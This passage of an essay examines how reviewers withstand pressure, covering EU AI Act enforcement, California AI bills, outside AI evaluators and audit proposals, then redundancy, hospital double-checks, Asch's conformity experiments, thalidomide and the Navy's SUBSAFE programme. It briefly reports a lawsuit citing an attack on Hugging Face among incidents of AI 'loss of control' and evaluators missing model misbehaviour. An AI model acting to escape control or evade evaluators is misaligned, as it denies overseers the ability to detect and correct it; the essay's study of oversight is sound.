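The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the powers that evaluators lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

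A developer that dislikes the European Commission's findings cannot simply end the relationship. But the Commission needs experts, many of whom work for developers or depend on them for access. It also faces political pressure from abroad. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. He cannot dismiss European officials, but they have to consider how acting against an American model might affect European exporters.

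California legislators have considered two ways of organising private reviewers. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm from their models, which would have made certificates very valuable and given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The main protection against this was the attorney general's power to withdraw approval. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and created a public channel for reporting their misconduct.

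State officials can also sue a developer without its permission. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit usually follows the harm, but the prospect of one gives a developer a reason to listen to its reviewers beforehand. Bonta does not depend on OpenAI's goodwill, though he does face pressure from voters, who elect California's attorney general.

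A single federal law could weaken many state reviewers at once. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz objects to how much state law the draft would have overridden, though he says it was stronger in some ways than a rival federal bill. Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule instead of fifty state ones. But state regulators and courts can act when the federal government chooses not to, and a national rule that removed their powers would make oversight more dependent on the federal government.

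### One contractor used by several developers

Meta and Google have both linked incidents during tests of their models to Irregular, an outside security firm that evaluates AI systems. A shared contractor can repeat a mistake at both companies without any shared pressure, so giving the firm contracts that are harder to cancel would not prevent this kind of failure. The companies could use different contractors or have someone else check the test environment.

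METR could create a similar link between developers because it reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods fail to detect some kind of misbehaviour, METR may miss it at both companies. But an evaluator that has reviewed several developers can notice when one does something unusual. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire make OpenAI less dependent on METR's methods, provided they do not all use the same tests.

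### Proposals for professional AI audits

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers. It raised $7.5 million, some from AI company employees, according to The Decoder. AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

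That month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits of a whole company, covering its models, its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current work reaches only the first level. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second soon, and say that the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

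The distinction is useful because two reports can reach the same conclusion based on very different evidence. A finding of no serious problem means little if the company chose all the documents the reviewers saw. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, because a new model or changed safeguards can make a report outdated within days.

Several of their recommendations address pressure on auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company under review. Without a legal requirement, demand for audits would have to come partly from business customers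 and insurers. An insurer that has to pay for damage has a strong reason to want an accurate audit, but a developer can avoid this scrutiny by going without insurance.

Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could get more business if audits became common. These contributors also know better than most people how developers restrict access. According to the paper, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

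Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's history is a reason for modest expectations. It had inspected KPMG for years before the firm's last audit of Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank still chose and paid KPMG itself.

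## What keeps a layer working under pressure

Organisations often respond to a failed review by adding another layer, as Congress did when it created a board to inspect auditors after Enron collapsed. In the battery example, protecting one existing layer from pressure reduced the risk far more than adding a fifth. Even the fifth layer's small benefit depended on the other reviewers staying as careful as before.

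### How an extra layer can backfire

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure, for reasons that also apply to reviewers.

An added component can disable the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, also disable every other engine. Suppose each engine fails on 1 flight in 100. A plane with one engine then crashes on 10 flights in 1,000, a plane with two on 8, and a plane with three on 12, because the third engine is more likely to start a fire than to save the plane. A reviewer can do similar damage if she approves early and everyone after her defers to her.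 Extra engines also help little against a cause outside the aircraft. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) discusses a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash.

People may also relax when they know that others are checking, which Sagan called social shirking. A safety officer, unlike a spare pump, can ease off because she knows that the regulator will look at the battery after her. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) suspected that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers. He was guessing, and the reviewers may instead have relied on the same wrong drawing.

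Finally, people who feel protected may take more risk. Sagan thought this explained the Challenger launch better than schedule pressure or Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's managers changed their minds after a Marshall official reminded them that a second O-ring would seal if the first did not. But since 1982 NASA had listed the joint as having no backup. Sagan's theory explains which argument the managers used, but they may have found such a weak argument convincing because of pressure from their customer.

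The size of these effects is hard to estimate. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had published data on them and that the results depend heavily on the assumed model. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Five guards together are then 56 percent effective, and six are useless. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards are 92 percent effective. Bunn added that some guards who expected to run from an attack they thought hopeless might stand and fight as part of a larger force.

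Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found that shared errors could make adding guards counterproductive. Shirking made this worse, but greater risk-taking did not cause it. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show that they are coherent but not how strong the effects are in real organisations.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have better data on what a second checker adds. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a child. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observations with patients' records.

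The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse checked only 36 of them, or 1 percent, independently. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. A nurse who has just heard what the dose should be is likely to see that number on the syringe.

The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. This is evidence against the usual kind of double-check, but it provides little evidence about independent ones because there were so few.

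Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the rules did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. A nurse who asks for a second opinion probably has a doubt and wants an answer. She may also be more careful in general, in which case the second check explains only part of the difference.

Other studies have mixed results on double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, linked double-checking with lower odds that an error would be harmful. But *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking works better than single-checking, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

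Each double-check in the study by Westbrook and colleagues took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Norman observed that the most dedicated workers will work around a safety measure that stops them from doing their jobs. A nurse with six patients waiting has a good reason to hurry. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double-checking.

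When two nurses check a dose, the second could work it out before hearing the first nurse's answer. This fits Whaley and Kelly's advice to nuclear analysts. They thought that errors are related when people share a wrong picture of the situation, and that new information from any source can break the link, as can a shift change or even a trip to the toilet. New information has no effect if people explain it away, though, and pressure gives them a reason to do that.

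### Separate funding and random assignment

Separate funding and random assignment give a reviewer less reason to please the client. The best evidence is the Gujarat trial, where auditors falsely passed far fewer readings under rules that included both.

Random assignment works best when there are many competent reviewers and the task is standard, such as measuring smoke from a boiler. A new reviewer has to spend time learning how the plant works and may need the plant's staff to explain it. For frontier AI, so few organisations can do the work that a random draw would often pick one with ties to the developer. Even if embedded AI evaluators were funded separately, the developer could still withdraw their access.

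### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

Job security protects reviewers from the most obvious penalty for an unwelcome finding, which is losing their jobs. Some evidence comes from elected judges, who decide similar cases throughout their terms. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, found that trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. The law had not changed, but the judges were closer to facing voters who might remove them for seeming lenient.

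The same finding suggests that renewable terms are risky. A reviewer with a five-year term may become more cautious by the fifth year, when someone has to decide whether to reappoint her. A single long term avoids this, but she may still want a job in the industry afterwards. A long term also protects reviewers who are lazy or wrong, so an organisation needs a way to remove them for bad work without letting the person under review decide what counts as bad work.

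### Stop rules and the burden of proof

A stop rule sets in advance which result will stop a project. Suppose the battery company decides in March that it will postpone the launch if more than one of forty batteries overheats. When two overheat in October, the engineers can no longer quietly decide that the test equipment was probably to blame. They have to ask for an exception, and somebody has to sign it. In March nobody knew whether the rule would cost them a bonus, which made it easier to write honestly.

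The evidence for stop rules comes mainly from individual cases, and some of it is discouraging. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings was a stop rule, but the manager who imposed it also waived it for six flights. Exceptions are necessary because the test equipment might really be broken, but someone who does not have to meet the deadline should decide whether to grant them.

Stop rules cannot cover every problem, so an organisation also needs a rule for uncertain cases. Let p be the probability that the battery is unsafe, H the harm from selling an unsafe battery and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Selling it makes sense only if

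pH < (1 − p)D

If a fire would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, proceeding is justified only if the probability of a fire is below about 1 in 1,000. That is very hard to show after two unexplained failures in forty, so a company that places the burden of proof on those who want to proceed would wait.

When the applicant bears the burden of proof, small companies may be unable to afford the tests, and some safe products will never reach the market because nobody can prove they are safe. Where a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, H is small and the opposite rule may be better.

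### Asch's experiments and the first dissenter

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described experiments on how people behave when everyone around them gives an obviously wrong answer. A group of college men compared the lengths of lines on cards and announced their answers aloud. All but one worked for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on most rounds. People who judged the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but the real participants went along with the majority in 36.8 percent of their answers.

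Asch then told one of his assistants to answer correctly. With this single ally, participants gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often. Errors also fell sharply, to 9 percent, when the dissenter gave an answer even further from the truth than the majority's. But when the ally joined the majority halfway through, errors returned to about their original level.

A single objection may therefore help other reviewers to object, which is a good reason to give dissenters a direct route to the person who decides. With an official route, Rodney Rocha could have sent his email about Columbia without bypassing his managers, and other engineers could have seen that he shared their concern. Organisations can also ask reviewers to write their verdicts before discussion. In one version of Asch's experiment, participants wrote their answers privately, and conformity dropped by about two thirds.

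But Asch's participants could see the right answer and risked only a few minutes of embarrassment among strangers. Reviewers usually have ambiguous evidence and may lose much more. In Franzen and Mader's 2023 replication, *The Power of Social Influence*, Swiss students gave the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, and 25 percent of the time when they were paid for correct answers. An ally can make a reviewer feel less alone but cannot replace a bonus she loses for disagreeing, and neither experiment tested the effect of losing money for disagreeing.

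Having an ally is not enough if neither person has a vote on the decision, as Boisjoly and Thompson found at Thiokol. A direct route to the decision-maker takes up senior people's time, because they have to hear objections that turn out to be mistaken.

### Checks on the checkers

Reviewers who expect someone to repeat a random sample of their work, as in Gujarat, have a reason to be accurate. Bunn described a similar test for nuclear guards, in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. The guards know when the test is happening, so they are less likely to shirk than on an ordinary night. Bunn wanted independent teams to design such tests, because guards are unlikely to seriously consider that they might be shirking.

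Staged tests are artificial, so the sample of repeated reviews should include some that reviewers completed close to a real deadline. Repeating a review can double the work, and the people who repeat it need protection from pressure too. Nobody reviews the top layer, so it is important to publish enough evidence for others to find its mistakes.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a new drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

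Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Each time the company submitted more information, the 60 days began again, and she found the new information insufficient. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. She asked Merrell about this and later about the drug's safety in pregnancy. The company contacted the FDA about fifty times and complained to her superiors.

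In November 1961 a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, connected thalidomide with severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had only 17 known cases, some of them from tablets that Merrell had given to doctors for trials. Merrell didn't need Kelsey's approval to distribute these tablets, and it gave out more than 2.5 million.

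Kelsey risked a reputation for being obstructive and, perhaps, her superiors' patience. But Merrell did not pay or choose her and could not dismiss her, and her superiors supported her. She also only had to say that evidence was missing. If she had had to prove that thalidomide caused birth defects, she would have failed, because nobody knew that yet.

Job security cannot be the whole explanation, since other FDA reviewers had it too. Earlier in 1960, the agency had approved another Merrell drug, MER/29, which lowered cholesterol but turned out to cause cataracts. Merrell had falsified some of the animal tests, so a reviewer with nothing to fear could still have approved the drug. Kelsey's case is also unusual because the disaster happened in other countries, which showed what her refusal had prevented. If Merrell had applied only in the United States, she might have been remembered as the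 official who kept a useful sedative from patients for no good reason.

### SUBSAFE and the power to stop a submarine

The US Navy began its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the USS Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan (2003), who was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that the exact cause is unknown, but that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

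SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it to surface after flooding. It divides responsibility between three offices:

- The programme manager builds or repairs the submarine and is responsible for its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the safety requirements, and the programme manager cannot waive them without its approval.
- The safety office audits the work and manages the certification process.

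Each office can stop certification until the others have dealt with its concern. A programme manager who has fallen behind therefore has to persuade two offices that are not responsible for the schedule. The Navy also puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail. It will not certify even good work without "objective quality evidence", such as signed weld records and test results.

NASA (2002) studied the submarine programme to learn from it and published an interim report six weeks before the Columbia accident. It found that the programme's safety office was relatively immune to budget pressure because of the rule "no certification, no submarine". Cutting the office's budget to save time would probably have caused delays instead. The shuttle could fly with a weak safety office, so cutting NASA's office did not delay a launch.

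The safety office's staff could annoy a shipyard or an admiral by objecting, but objecting is their job and they do not have to deliver the submarine. Approving bad work is riskier for them than in most organisations, because people sign for it personally. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on each submarine during its trials. But the separation is incomplete, because the executive in charge of submarine programmes also gives each new submarine its final certification. The system therefore depends on the other offices using their power to object before the decision reaches him.

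Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost one, the USS Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. He was defending his own programme, and submarines had improved in other ways since 1915, so SUBSAFE does not deserve all the credit. But he also acknowledged that reviews in the mid-1980s found that success had made people complacent and they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy set up the separate safety office only in 1985, 22 years after the programme began.

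Evidence can also be false. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a former director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud for falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. She had done it for decades, and the auditors who checked the paperwork had not noticed.

### Wrongly launching and wrongly holding back

A protected reviewer can still be mistaken, and people who know little about a product may block it because they do not understand it. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann (1993) distinguished two errors an agency can make, an unsafe launch and a needless delay. Requiring every reviewer to approve reduces unsafe launches but increases needless delays, while letting any one reviewer approve does the opposite. Heimann argued that political pressure over cost and schedule had led NASA to guard more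 against needless delays and less against unsafe launches.

The battery example can show both errors. The table uses the same miss rates as before and assumes that each ordinary layer independently blocks 5 percent of safe designs. The layer immune to pressure is stricter and blocks 15 percent.

| Arrangement | Unsafe designs approved | Safe designs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary layer | 15% | 5% |
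| Four ordinary layers, any one can approve | 41% | Almost none |
| Four ordinary layers, all must approve | 1.3% | 19% |
| Eight ordinary layers, all must approve | 0.2% | 34% |
| Three ordinary layers and one immune to pressure, all must approve | 0.2% | 27% |

Protecting one layer gives about the same safety as adding four more, and it blocks fewer safe designs even though the protected reviewer is three times as strict. It would no longer block fewer safe designs if the protected reviewer were much less competent. If she blocked 30 percent of safe designs, the arrangement that includes her would block 40 percent.

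Drug regulation shows that wrongly delaying a drug can be a serious problem. In October 1962, partly because of thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs without much improving their quality. Critics replied that the number had already been falling, and fell in other countries too. Either way, patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than those a bad drug kills, so a reviewer may face more blame for a wrong approval than for a wrong delay.

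In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews by letting the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the law meant to correct excessive caution brought back some of the pressure that makes reviewers miss dangers.

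### Who can change the rules

These protections do little if the person causing the pressure can remove them. President Trump dismissed inspectors general despite a law that required notice and reasons, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by revising its own policy. Protections last longer when changing them requires the agreement of someone outside the organisation. An FDA commissioner who wanted faster approvals, for example, could not bring back the 60-day rule without an act of Congress. But this makes bad rules equally hard to change.

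A leader can also weaken a layer without changing any rules by letting it run short of skilled people. American submarine production fell from five a year to one every two years in the early 1990s, and by 1998 the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE was losing about 750 engineers a year, according to NASA. The command then got permission to hire more graduates than it immediately needed, so that experienced engineers could train them before retiring. It hired about 1,000, but departures left a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that further cuts still made him worry whether the Navy could properly oversee the building and repair of its submarines.
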